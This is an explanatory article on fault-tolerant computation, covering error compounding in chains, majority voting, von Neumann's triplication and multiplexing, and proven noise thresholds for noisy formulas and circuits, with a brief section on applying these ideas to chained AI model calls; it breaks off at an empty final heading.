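# Reliable computation from unreliable components and error-correction thresholds

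## How errors build up in a chain and how redundancy can stop them

Reliable computation from unreliable components is a branch of computer science and engineering that studies machines whose parts sometimes fail. Its central finding is that extra parts, arranged to detect errors or override them by majority vote, can make such a machine as reliable as its designer likes, if the parts fail rarely enough and their failures are close enough to independent. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) gave early constructions for networks of idealised relays and neurons. Engineers have since used the idea in flight computers, and physicists rely on it in trying to build quantum computers. More recently, several groups have tried it on long tasks in which a program calls an AI model many times in a row.

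A component is the smallest part that can fail as a unit, such as a logic gate, an operation on a qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit), or one call to an AI model. The component error rate, ε, is the probability that one component gives a wrong output on one use. A chain is a sequence of n steps in which each step uses the result of the one before. Redundancy means extra components or repeated steps used only to catch or outvote errors.

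### The compounding formula

Take a chain whose faults are independent, meaning that a failure at one step does not change the probability of a failure at another, and assume that a single wrong step ruins the result. Each step comes out right with probability 1 − ε, so the whole chain comes out right with probability

(1 − ε)^n.

At an error rate of 1%, a chain of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, a hundred steps 37% of the time, and a thousand steps about 4 times in 100,000. The first error comes after 100 steps on average. For a small error rate ε, the chance that all n steps succeed is approximately e^(−nε), so it depends mainly on the product of length and error rate. A 99% chance of success over 1,000 steps requires a product of about 0.01, or one error per 100,000 uses of a component. A chain ten times longer needs an error rate ten times lower to succeed as often.

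*Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Richard Hamming, 1950) shows why this problem is acute in computers by comparing them with telephone exchanges. An exchange has many more or less independent paths, so a passing fault gives one caller a wrong number. A digital computer usually does its work along one long path that uses the same equipment many times, so an undetected failure invalidates everything after it. Hamming's employer, Bell Telephone Laboratories, had built two relay computers with 8,900 relays between them. In their early period a relay failed only about once in two to three million operations, but this still came to two or three failures a day.

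The formula depends on both of its assumptions. If the chain carries only a yes or a no, a second error can undo the first, and the chance of a right final answer falls towards one half instead of zero. Von Neumann calculated that when a memory cell must keep re-sending one bit, the margin by which its chance of being right exceeds one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε on every cycle. At ε = 1%, a thousand cycles leave a margin of about one part in a billion. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the other ninety-nine are faultless. The average error rate per step is again 1%, yet 99% of the runs succeed. Clustered errors therefore ruin fewer runs of a chain without redundancy than the formula predicts, but they make redundancy, the remedy described next, much less effective.

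### Majority votes

An old remedy for error is the majority vote: run several copies and take the answer that more than half of them give. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed it for collective decisions in 1785. Let three copies each err with probability η, independently, and let a perfect voter compare them. (The letter η stands for the error rate of whatever goes into the vote, which may be a whole machine.) The vote goes wrong when exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3η²(1 − η), or when all three are, which has probability η³. Together these make

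3η² − 2η³.

Voting among three copies lowers the error probability from η by η(1 − η)(1 − 2η), so it helps only when η is below one half and makes errors more likely when η is above it. At η = 1%, the vote is wrong 0.03% of the time, about 34 times less often than a single copy. At η = 40%, it is still wrong 35% of the time, a small improvement for three times the work.

The placement of the votes therefore strongly affects reliability. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, considered a computer that must run without repair for as long as its mean time to failure. One such machine survives with probability 37%. Three complete machines with a single vote at the end do worse, at 31% by the formula above. Dividing the machine into 60 modules, tripling each module and voting on its output raises the probability to 95%. Lyons and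 Vanderkulk were analyzing parts that fail permanently, but the same arithmetic applies to temporary errors.

The chain of 1,000 steps behaves likewise. Three complete runs will almost never include two right ones, so a vote at the end is useless. Voting at every step, with ε = 1% and a perfect voter, gives these results:

| Copies per step | Error per step after the vote | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
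|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 99.999% | 99% |

A chain a thousand times longer needs only four more copies per step. Each extra pair of copies divides the error of a step by roughly 30, so two extra pairs divide it by about 900, which nearly offsets the thousandfold increase in length. Another four copies per step would do the same for a billion steps.

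In general, the error of a vote among r copies is at most (4η(1 − η))^(r/2), which falls exponentially as r grows, while the chain's chance of failure rises at most in proportion to n. To hold that chance to some small δ, it is enough to take

r = 2 ln(n/δ) / ln(1/(4η(1 − η))),

and so the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the chain length. The denominator is the catch. It shrinks to nothing as η approaches one half, and at η = 40% the 1,000-step chain needs more than 400 copies per step to reach 99%. Cleverer ways of counting votes cannot remove the logarithm. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved that for some chains any method that only samples answers at the current step, with no outside signal of correctness, needs a number of calls per step that grows as log(n/δ).

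The voter is itself a component and can fail. The copies may also fail together, as three electric clocks do when the power goes out. Faults that coincide more often than independence predicts are called correlated faults. Either problem sets a minimum error rate that adding copies cannot reduce. If each copy has a 1% error rate and a tenth of those errors strike every copy at once, each step keeps an error rate of at least 0.1%, and the 1,000-step chain succeeds at most 37% of the time, however many copies are used. A single voter that errs once in 1,000 uses limits the chain to the same success rate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) assumes this error rate for the voter in its model of three AI agents.

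### Thresholds

The outputs of several votes can be the inputs to another. For example, nine copies in three groups of three yield three answers, and a second round votes on those. If a function f gives the error rate after one round from the error rate η before it, applying f repeatedly gives the error rate after many rounds. With perfect voters, f(η) = 3η² − 2η³. Starting from 40%, successive rounds give 35%, 28%, 20%, 10%, 2.8%, 0.24% and 0.0017%. The error rate falls slowly at first and then very fast, because f reduces a small error rate η to about 3η². Starting from 60%, the same rounds lead to near-certain error. An error rate of exactly 50% stays the same, and this dividing point is a simple example of a threshold.

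Von Neumann asked what happens when the voters are as fallible as everything else and reverse their result with probability ε. The function becomes

f(η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

and now the outcome turns on ε. With ε = 5%, every starting error below one half settles at 5.9%. With ε = 20%, a signal that begins with an error of only 10% comes out of successive rounds at 22%, 27%, 31% and 34%, and creeps on up to 50%. It ends as a coin toss wherever it began. The change from one behaviour to the other comes at ε = 1/6, where the low resting point disappears.

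A threshold in the full sense is a component error rate below which added redundancy can bring the final error as close to zero as desired, and above which it cannot. In the example, the error stays at 5.9% because the last voter's own mistakes go straight to the output. Von Neumann removed that floor by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires. The figure of one sixth is also specific to this arrangement. Another gate, or the same gate wired differently, has a different f and therefore a different threshold.

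### Correction, and detection with a retry

A vote among copies between one step and the next is a restoring step, an operation that computes nothing new but brings a partly corrupted state back towards the correct one. A long computation needs restoring steps throughout because, as Gács (1986) observed, information stored anywhere in the machine decays unless something actively maintains it. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a proposal for building systems out of many small language models, also distinguishes voting once on finished answers from interleaving restoring steps, which allows deeper computations.

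Error-correcting codes can restore data using fewer extra bits than copying. Hamming's code protects four data bits with three check bits, for a total of seven, while triplication would use twelve. Each check bit is set to make the number of 1s even in a particular group of positions. If one of the seven bits flips, some of the checks fail, and the pattern of failures, read as a binary number, gives the position of the wrong bit. The machine then flips that bit back.

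Hamming turned to error correction because he was frustrated with machines that could only detect errors. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Richard Wesley Hamming*, he came in one Monday in 1947 to collect results from a relay computer that had been running unattended since Friday, and found that it had failed early on and produced nothing. Self-checking circuits kept errors in such machines from going undetected, but an error often halted the computation. Detection and correction draw on the same redundancy. How much of each a code can provide depends on its distance, the smallest number of errors that can turn one valid codeword into another. A designer can use a code with distance five to correct any two errors, to correct one and detect up to three, or to detect four and correct none.

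Detecting an error does not repair it. The system usually returns to a checkpoint, a saved state that has passed a check, and tries again from there. A verifier is the procedure that accepts or rejects each result. If the verifier never errs, a step takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average, so the 1,000-step chain with a 1% error rate needs about 1,010 attempts and as many checks, compared with 5,000 calls for five-way voting, and it finishes with no errors. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this feedback removes the logarithmic factor from the number of calls needed. Retrying also works with a component that is right less than half the time; one that fails nine times in ten needs ten attempts per step on average.

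The chain's reliability then depends on the verifier. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steps that fail because they run out of permitted attempts from steps that fail because they accept a wrong result. Allowing more attempts reduces only the first kind of failure. It doesn't change the share of accepted results that are wrong, as long as the component and the check stay the same. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing 99% success over 1,000 steps requires that share to be below about one in 100,000. If components err 1% of the time, a verifier that never rejects a right answer must still catch about 999 of every 1,000 wrong ones.

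### The question for AI

Language models, the AI systems that generate text in response to a prompt, now often work in chains. A program breaks a long task into steps, gives each step to a model, and includes the answer in the next prompt. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the compounding formula to such workflows and gets a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error when each step is 99% accurate.

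Dividing the work among several models does not by itself stop errors from building up. Each model handles a different piece, so there are no duplicate results to outvote a mistake, and every handoff can also fail. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimated from 1,012 records of multi-agent runs that about one briefing in sixteen led to work that missed its target.

Redundancy is easy to add, since anyone can send the same prompt more than once. A plurality vote then picks the most frequent answer, which can be right even when fewer than half of the answers are, provided that no wrong answer is more common. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a puzzle of over a million steps by voting on each move. But the puzzle's steps were laid out in advance, and each had one right move. Much of the work people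 want to delegate has neither feature. Repeated calls to one model may also share its blind spots, and *Cognitive Cells* treats copies of a single frozen model as a maximally correlated ensemble.

A long task split into many fallible model calls might be made dependable in the way that a computer built from fallible parts is. That depends on whether the calls' error rate is below a threshold, whether their errors are independent enough for a vote to help, and whether anything can restore or check the state of the work between calls.

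## Von Neumann's 1952 constructions: triplication and multiplexing

Von Neumann presented his constructions in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and published them in 1956. He modeled a machine as a network of simple gates, which he called organs. Each gate has one output, either on or off, and each time it is used, it gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the other gates. He asked whether such gates could form a network that computes any given function with a final probability of error of at most δ, and how small δ could be.

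### Why an unprotected machine forgets

Von Neumann's first example of failure is the memory cell from the previous section, a loop in which a gate's output returns to its own input. After s cycles, the amount by which its probability of being correct exceeds 1/2 has shrunk by a factor of (1 − 2ε)^s. With ε = 0.5%, this margin halves about every 69 cycles. Von Neumann described the end state as irrelevance rather than error, since the output no longer depends on the stored value, whereas an output that was always wrong could be reversed to recover it.

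If a machine delivers its answer on a single line, its final error probability δ is at least ε, the error probability of the last gate. Triplication, von Neumann's first construction, stops errors from growing with the length of the computation but does not remove this limit. Multiplexing also removes the limit, by carrying the answer on many lines.

### The noisy majority gate

Both constructions depend on what happens when a fallible gate takes a vote. The gate's output is wrong if it passes on a wrong majority or reverses a right one, which gives the function from the previous section:

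f(η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The limit of one sixth is easiest to see in terms of the margin m = ½ − η. With this substitution, the margin after the vote is

(1 − 2ε)(3m/2 − 2m³).

When a signal is close to a coin toss, its margin m is small and the cubed term is negligible. The vote then multiplies the margin by 1.5, and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The margin grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) > 1, which means ε < 1/6. Above 1/6, the margin shrinks from any starting point, because the cubed term reduces it further.

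The error levels that a vote leaves unchanged are η = ½ and

η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

When ε is below one sixth, any signal that starts with an error under one half moves towards the lower of these two roots and stays there. A signal that is wrong more than half the time settles at the upper root, so the gate preserves it as a reliable falsehood. As ε rises to one sixth, the two roots meet at one half, and beyond it they cease to be real numbers. Successive votes give these error rates:

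| Round of voting | ε = 5%, poor signal | ε = 20%, perfect signal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 20% |
| 2 | 32% | 26% |
| 4 | 21% | 33% |
| 6 | 11% | 37% |
| 8 | 6.6% | 40% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 42% |
| In the long run | 5.9% | 50% |

Gates with an error rate below one sixth can restore a signal that was barely better than chance, while gates with a higher error rate eventually lose even a perfect signal. But a component error rate ε just under one sixth isn't much use. The signal's error rate settles near 11% when ε is 8%, and at 38% when ε is 16%. Later work proved that one sixth is the exact limit for a broad class of circuits with three-input gates.

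Von Neumann owed part of this approach to two young physicists, Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann. According to *Keith Brueckner (1924–2014). A biographical memoir* (2023), they worked on the problem during a summer at the University of Illinois. Gell-Mann said in an interview for Web of Stories that they aimed to build a reliable computer from very unreliable vacuum tubes. They planned to do each operation three times, take a majority vote, and repeat this many times with the voting units connected at random. They assumed parts that were right only slightly more than half the time, and wanted to prove that the errors would still fall exponentially.

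Von Neumann visited as a paid consultant for a day or so. Gell-Mann remembered him solving the cubic equation for the voter in his head, but not supplying the proof. If the voters were to be as bad as the other parts, the proof was hard to find because an error rate of 49% is far above the limit of one sixth, and a majority gate that errs that often makes almost any signal worse. The lectures thank both men for "some important stimuli" and credit them with suggesting the Sheffer stroke gate, whereas Gell-Mann recalled a footnote about the majority voter.

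### Triplication through a whole circuit

A vote helps only where the inputs ought to agree. Most gates in a computer combine different pieces of information, and a majority gate used this way gives no such protection. If its correct inputs are on, on and off, a single error in either of the first two changes the result. For this general case, von Neumann used a cautious upper bound of ε + 3η on the output error. The bound holds even if the input errors are dependent, but it is always larger than η, so it grows with every layer in a network made only of computing gates.

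He therefore alternated computing with voting. Suppose there is already a protected version of the circuit up to some depth, and that each of its outputs is wrong with probability at most η₁. To add one more computing gate, the designer builds three complete copies of the protected version. For each signal that the new gate needs, a majority gate votes on the three copies, which brings the error down to f(η₁). The new gate then combines the voted signals, and its output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3f(η₁). The designer can go on adding layers indefinitely if the error ends up no higher than it began:

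ε + 3f(η₁) ≤ η₁.

When the error rates are small, this is roughly 4ε + 9η₁² ≤ η₁. The term 4ε covers new errors in the computing gate and its three voters, and 9η₁² covers earlier errors that the voting fails to correct. The approximate inequality has a solution only if ε is at most 1/144, or 0.69%. With von Neumann's full equation, the limit is 0.73%, where the outputs are wrong 6% of the time. Keeping the output error rate to 2% requires a gate error rate of at most 0.41%.

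This is more than twenty times stricter than one sixth, because a voter with an error rate near one sixth can barely preserve a signal and cannot also correct the errors that computing adds. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) distinguishes the two kinds of limit as a denoising threshold and a computation threshold.

Von Neumann remarked that several rounds of voting per computing step would raise the 0.73% limit, which he did not regard as fundamental. Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, analysed a scheme of this kind with gates that output the minority value of three inputs. His bound for the computing steps is tighter because it recognises that when the correct inputs are split two to one, the output is correct as long as the two that agree are right and the gate works. With one correcting step per computing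 step, his scheme tolerates a component error rate of 1.6%. More correcting steps raise the limit to about 9.5%, but the slowdown grows without bound as the error rate approaches that limit.

Circuit size is a far more serious problem for von Neumann's version than its noise limit. Every new layer needs three complete copies of everything before it, so a circuit with a depth of μ gates grows to about 3^μ gates. For a depth of 160, which von Neumann thought not excessive for an ordinary calculation, this comes to about 2 × 10^76 gates, somewhat more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

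The thousand-step chain in the previous section needed only five copies per step because its voter was perfect, so all the copies of the next step could start from the same voted answer. If the voter can fail, its mistakes reach every copy that starts from its answer. Triplication avoids this by giving each copy its own voters and a separate history. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared the difficulty to the old question of who will watch the watchman, and considered this first solution of logical importance only.

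### Multiplexing

Multiplexing keeps the number of copies fixed however deep the circuit is. Von Neumann replaced every line in the original circuit with a bundle of N lines, all meant to carry the same bit. If at least 93% of the lines are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are on, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Since N different gates drive the N lines, no single gate can spoil the result, so the method avoids the limit set by the last component. However, the final output is now a bundle rather than a single line, and whoever reads it must be able to tell mostly on from mostly off.

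Von Neumann did his calculations for the Sheffer stroke, now usually called a NAND gate. It has two inputs, and its output is off only when both are on. Copies of this one gate are enough to build any logic circuit.

The multiplexed machine replaces each original gate with an executive organ, which is N gates side by side, each receiving one line from each of the two input bundles. The executive organ does the computing, but it also spreads errors. Suppose both bundles should be on and 7% of the lines in each are wrongly off. A gate gives the wrong output if either of its inputs is wrong, so even with faultless gates, about 13.5% of the output lines are wrong after one operation, which puts the signal in the forbidden zone.

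A restoring organ then brings the bundle back towards all on or all off. It splits each line in two, shuffles the resulting lines, and feeds them in pairs to another N NAND gates. If a fraction α of the lines was on, a fraction 1 − α² will be on afterwards. This reverses the signal, so the organ has a second stage of the same kind to turn it back, and the overall effect is

α → 1 − (1 − α²)² = 2α² − α⁴.

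Repeating this operation drives any fraction above 61.8% towards one and any fraction below it towards zero. With majority gates, a single stage is enough and the dividing line is 50%. Von Neumann compared the arrangement to electrical circuits in which some vacuum tubes perform logic and others only amplify.

The restoring organ depends on the shuffle. When a line splits, its two copies are identical, so if both went into the same gate, the gate would pass on any error. A permutation of the wires sends the copies to different gates, so that each gate compares two lines whose errors, if any, probably have different causes. Von Neumann assumed that the permutation was random.

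His formulas also show where the noise limit comes from. Take ε = 0.5% and the worst permitted inputs, two bundles that should be on and have 7% of their lines wrong:

| Stage | Share of lines that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Input bundles | 7% |
| After the executive organ | 13.9% |
| After the first restoring stage | 2.4% |
| After the second restoring stage | 5.2% |

The first restoring stage is very effective because its inputs should be off, and wrong inputs make a NAND gate err only if both are wrong. In the second stage the inputs should be on, and one wrong input is enough to cause an error, so some of the gain is lost. The bundle still comes out with fewer wrong lines than it had going in. With ε = 1.07%, the same calculation ends at 7.0%, exactly where it started. This is von Neumann's limit of 0.0107. It is a threshold in the full sense because below it a large enough bundle makes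 the risk of malfunction as small as desired, while above it the risk stays above some fixed level however many lines the bundle has.

The figure applies to this design, not to NAND gates in general. *NAND Multiplexing*, a case study for PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic systems, cites a later result that NAND gates can tolerate an error rate of 8.9%. Roy and Beiu point out in *Majority Multiplexing* that the circuits that achieve this do not use von Neumann's multiplexing.

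### How many lines it takes

In the worst case at ε = 0.5%, the output has 5.2% of its lines wrong on average, against a permitted 7%. The actual share varies by chance from one operation to the next, and the bundle must be large enough to make a jump across this narrow gap very unlikely. The typical variation shrinks with the square root of N. By von Neumann's formula, the gap is worth about two standard deviations at 1,000 lines and six at 10,000. He gave these probabilities that a multiplexed gate malfunctions in one operation:

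| Lines per bundle (N) | Probability of malfunction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ |

The editor of a 2010 version of the lectures recalculated the table and got probabilities up to five times higher, which would make little difference to the number of lines required.

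At 1,000 lines, the multiplexed gate fails more often than a single gate, which errs 0.5% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiplexing, since the table assumes inputs that have already decayed to the 7% level, and most bundles would be cleaner than that. Still, this design needs considerable redundancy before it guarantees any benefit. Beyond that point, each additional thousand lines cuts the probability of malfunction by a factor of seven to ten.

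Von Neumann applied the table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every five microseconds. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would make two or three errors every microsecond. He wanted it to run for eight hours between errors on average. The tubes act 1.4 × 10¹³ times in eight hours, so each action may fail with a probability of only 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, which requires bundles of about 14,000 lines. Multiplexing therefore multiplies the number of lines by about 14,000 and the number of gates by three times that, because every executive organ needs two restoring stages. With one tube per gate, the machine would need about 100 million tubes.

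Increasing the bundles by a quarter, from 14,000 to 17,500 lines, makes the machine 1,600 times more reliable. Von Neumann also tried figures for the human nervous system: 10¹³ basic units, each acting ten times a second, with one serious error in 10,000 years. That is about two trillion times as many actions as the computer performs in eight hours, yet it only doubles the bundle size, to 28,000 lines. The number of lines grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of operations, as the number of copies did in the chain with perfect voters. But the multiplier on the logarithm is very large here, because the gates err at nearly half the rate at which the method stops working. Gates closer to that limit need even more copies, and Roy and Beiu estimate around a million for gates that fail 1% of the time.

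Von Neumann concluded that multiplexing was impractical with the components of his day. He allowed that future technology might change this and that, on size alone, the scheme was not unreasonable for the brain, whose components are tiny and numerous. Engineers returned to multiplexing half a century later for nanoscale circuits, but they could use much less redundancy. Roy and Beiu describe up to 100 copies as economical and up to ten as practical.

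About ten years after the lectures, Warren McCulloch, the neurophysiologist whose idealised neurons von Neumann had adapted, wrote that von Neumann "was unhappy with his findings". The method needed far too many neurons, and real neurons seemed less reliable than it required. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch blamed the result partly on the choice of gates with only two inputs. He reported that if every neuron could receive all the lines of each bundle, ten neurons could replace 5,000 and still make only about one mistake in a million. His comparison assumes that a neuron with many inputs errs no more often than a neuron with two, which errs once in 200 times. His design also needs much more wiring in place of the extra neurons.

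### The assumptions von Neumann flagged

Von Neumann called his own treatment of error unsatisfactory and ad hoc, and believed the subject needed a theory modelled on thermodynamics. For multiplexing, he published the results of his main calculation but not the steps behind them. Pippenger notes that von Neumann gave only a heuristic argument that a circuit of L reliable gates can be replaced by one with no more than about L log L noisy gates. Roland Dobrushin and Sergei Ortyukov later proved this.

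Von Neumann's simplest assumption was that every gate always fails with the same probability ε, but he called this unrealistic. A NAND gate may well fail more often with both inputs on than with only one, its error rate may change with age or surroundings, and gates may differ from one another. He suggested finding the range of conditions in which every gate works acceptably and redoing the statistics within that range, but he did not attempt this.

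He also assumed that gates fail independently, although he thought it much more realistic to let failures depend on one another and on the state of the network. He suggested requiring only that a gate's chance of failure be at most ε in every state of the network. That would allow some dependence between faults, but it would still exclude a common cause that makes many gates fail together. Multiplexing cannot correct for such a cause, because a disturbance that reverses a tenth of the outputs in a clean bundle takes it past the 7% level however many lines it has.

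Even if the gates fail independently, the errors on the lines can become dependent as the signals move through the machine. The permutations are meant to prevent this, but von Neumann admitted that he had sidestepped the question of how to choose them. He suggested numbering the lines in binary and sending each line to the position given by moving the last digit of its number to the front. He thought it plausible that this would mix the lines well enough, but did not prove it. Later researchers found explicit wirings to replace the random ones, according to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023). Still, *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation* (2016) describes the random rewiring at every restoring stage as a major practical obstacle.

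The danger is greatest where a signal returns to a gate it has already passed through. Von Neumann warned that a machine without the permutations can retain and perpetuate its errors. He gave the example of a NAND gate that receives its own output on both inputs. It switches between on and off at every step, so it can store one bit by being on at either the even or the odd steps. If it errs once, it holds the wrong bit until it errs again. In a bundle of N such gates without the permutation, each line returns to the gate it came from, so the bundle is N separate memories, each decaying as the single loop does. With ε = 0.5%, about 7% of the lines are wrong after 15 steps, and adding more lines does not slow the decay.

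## The exact noise limits of logic circuits and what redundancy costs

Von Neumann's limit of one sixth applies only to repeated votes by noisy three-input majority gates. He suspected that it might hold more widely, but for 36 years nobody could rule out that other gates or better wiring would tolerate noisier parts. Between 1988 and 2007, a series of proofs established limits for all constructions of a certain kind.

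The proofs concern noisy circuits, which are networks of gates without feedback loops. Each gate has at most k inputs and, as in von Neumann's model, errs independently with probability ε. One gate produces the circuit's output. A formula is a tree-shaped circuit, in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. A formula must therefore recompute an intermediate result for each use, while a general circuit can compute it once and reuse it. This makes formulas larger but easier to analyse, because separate branches share no gates and so their errors are independent.

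The last gate alone makes the answer wrong with probability ε, so the proofs use a modest standard of reliability. For a given ε, a designer must be able to guarantee the same error limit, below one half, for every function, however many inputs it has. Circuits whose answers are always at least 51% likely to be right would meet this standard. A user with a perfect voter could then reach any accuracy by running the circuit many times, provided that the advantage over a coin toss does not shrink as the functions get larger.

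### How a bit fades in a large formula

In *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, Pippenger (1988) was the first to prove that at some error rate below one half, no formula can compute reliably. The result was not obvious, because noise can help a computation as well as harm it. Randomised algorithms appear to benefit from chance, and a formula that works with noisy gates may fail with perfect ones.

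The argument starts from the number of inputs the function depends on. In a tree of three-input gates, at most 3 inputs can lie within one gate of the output, at most 9 within two, and at most 531,441 within twelve. If the function depends on a million bits, at least one of them must pass through at least thirteen gates on every path to the output.

If all the other bits are held at values for which this bit alone decides the answer, the formula has to relay that bit through at least thirteen noisy gates. A gate that errs with probability ε behaves like a perfect gate whose output is replaced by a fair coin toss with probability 2ε, since half of the tosses come out right anyway. The coin carries no information, so at most a fraction 1 − 2ε of the information about the bit gets through the gate. In a formula, the information a gate receives is at most the sum of the amounts on its k inputs,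 so each layer multiplies the information by at most k(1 − 2ε). When ε exceeds (k − 1)/(2k), this factor is less than one and the information fades with depth, whatever the gates compute. That limit is 25% for two-input gates and 33% for three-input gates.

Pippenger contrasted this with communication, where a line that reverses 40% of its bits can still carry messages as accurately as desired if the sender encodes them with enough redundancy. The theory of communication assumes that encoding and decoding are free of error, but in a noisy circuit the gates that do the decoding add errors of their own. *Reliable computation by networks in the presence of noise* (Feder, 1989) extended the result from formulas to general circuits.

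### Exact limits for formulas

For three-input gates, this left a gap between von Neumann's 1/6 and Pippenger's 1/3, which Hajek and Weller (1991) closed at 1/6 in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*. They tracked the chance that each wire is wrong when the relayed bit is 0 and when it is 1. Both numbers are needed because a wire that is always on is never wrong when the bit is 1 but carries no information. They proved that when ε is at least 1/6, no three-input gate preserves the bit better than a majority vote. At these error rates, repeated majority votes bring the output closer and closer to a coin toss, so the same must happen in every formula. With ε = 20%, for instance, any formula for a function of a million bits is wrong at least 44% of the time on some input, and any formula for a function of a billion bits at least 47% of the time.

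To show that 1/6 is the exact limit, Hajek and Weller also needed formulas that work at every error rate below it. Von Neumann's triplication works only up to 0.73%, or about 9.5% with repeated rounds of voting at each step. Hajek and Weller tolerated higher error rates by using the spare input of each computing gate. To combine two bits x and y, a gate takes one copy of x and two of y, and the second copy of y gives just enough protection to keep the output right more than half the time. Many layers of voting then reduce the error before the next computing gate.

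Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for formulas of gates with any odd number of inputs k:

β_k = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. As in von Neumann's calculation, the limit is the point where the gate's noise cancels what the vote adds to a weak signal's margin over a coin toss. A perfect vote multiplies that margin by 1.5 with three inputs, 1.875 with five and 2.19 with seven. The limit is 16.7% for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven. It approaches one half as k grows, but slowly. Tolerating an error rate of nearly 40% takes a gate with 39 inputs, which must be no noisier than that despite its size.

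Two-input gates are the most common kind, but they took longer because two inputs cannot form a majority. Evans and Pippenger, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, used pairs of NAND layers as the restoring step, as von Neumann had. If two independent copies of a signal that is on with probability p enter a NAND gate, the output is on with probability

(1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)p².

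For one value of p, the output is on exactly as often as the input. A signal slightly above this value and one slightly below it can represent the two states of a bit, and the gate pushes them further apart only if 2(1 − 2ε)p > 1. Together, these conditions require (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε) > 3/4, so ε must be below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%.

Evans and Pippenger proved that formulas of NAND gates work below this limit and that they fail above it if their inputs are noisy too. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, showed that neither perfect inputs nor other two-input gates would help. This was hard to prove because a single gate can strengthen a signal even above the limit. In Unger's example, an OR gate with an error rate of 10% receives two signals, each 0.1 more likely to be off for one value of the relayed bit than for the other. The gate raises this difference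 to 0.128. But the gain depends on the inputs being off 80% of the time, and the output is off only 61% of the time, so a second OR gate would slightly reduce the difference. Unger therefore weighted each difference by how unevenly the signal is split between on and off, and proved that no gate can increase the weighted difference at or above the limit.

The noise limit for gates with four, six or more inputs was still unsettled when Mozeika and Saad (2012) studied formulas that grow at random in *On reliable computation by noisy random Boolean formulas*. They found that, for gates that are on for exactly half of their input combinations, an even number of inputs has the same limit as the odd number below it. A four-input gate of this kind would then tolerate no more noise than a three-input one.

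### The gap for general circuits

Every formula is a circuit, so circuits can tolerate at least as much noise as formulas. It is harder to determine whether they can tolerate more, because when one gate feeds several others, later errors can share a cause and Hajek and Weller's argument no longer applies. Evans and Schulman lowered Feder's upper bound on tolerable noise by proving that a noisy gate passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information it receives; Pippenger's bound had been 1 − 2ε. Information therefore fades when k(1 − 2ε)² is less than one, and no circuit works if ε is at least 1/2 − 1/(2√k).

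| Inputs per gate | Exact limit for formulas | Evans and Schulman's ceiling for circuits | Feder's ceiling for circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% | 40% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% | 42.9% |

The true limit for circuits lies between the second and third columns. The upper bound may be too high because it assumes that a majority gate keeps all the information in its three inputs. The information in a weak signal is proportional to the square of its margin, so three independent weak signals carry three times as much as one. A majority vote multiplies the margin by 1.5, so it keeps only 2.25 times as much.

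Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020), in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, knew of no set of gates for which circuits and formulas have different limits, and Unger conjectured that the 8.9% limit applies to both. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, does not narrow the gap but extends the ceiling to gates that make one kind of mistake more often than the other. A gate that never turns on wrongly but fails to turn on 20% of the time when it should can pass on at most 80% of the information, compared with 64% for a gate that errs 10% of the time in each direction.

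A noise limit remains even when some of the gates are perfect. Shutty and colleagues considered formulas with noisy AND gates and perfect XOR gates, which are on when their two inputs differ. These formulas work only if the AND gates err less than one sixth of the time. The same paper gives a test for any set of gates, assuming that the designer may also choose among circuits at random. Reliable computation is possible exactly when the gates can form an inverter that is right more than half the time and an amplifier, a circuit that strengthens a slight majority among its inputs.

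### The price in layers and gates

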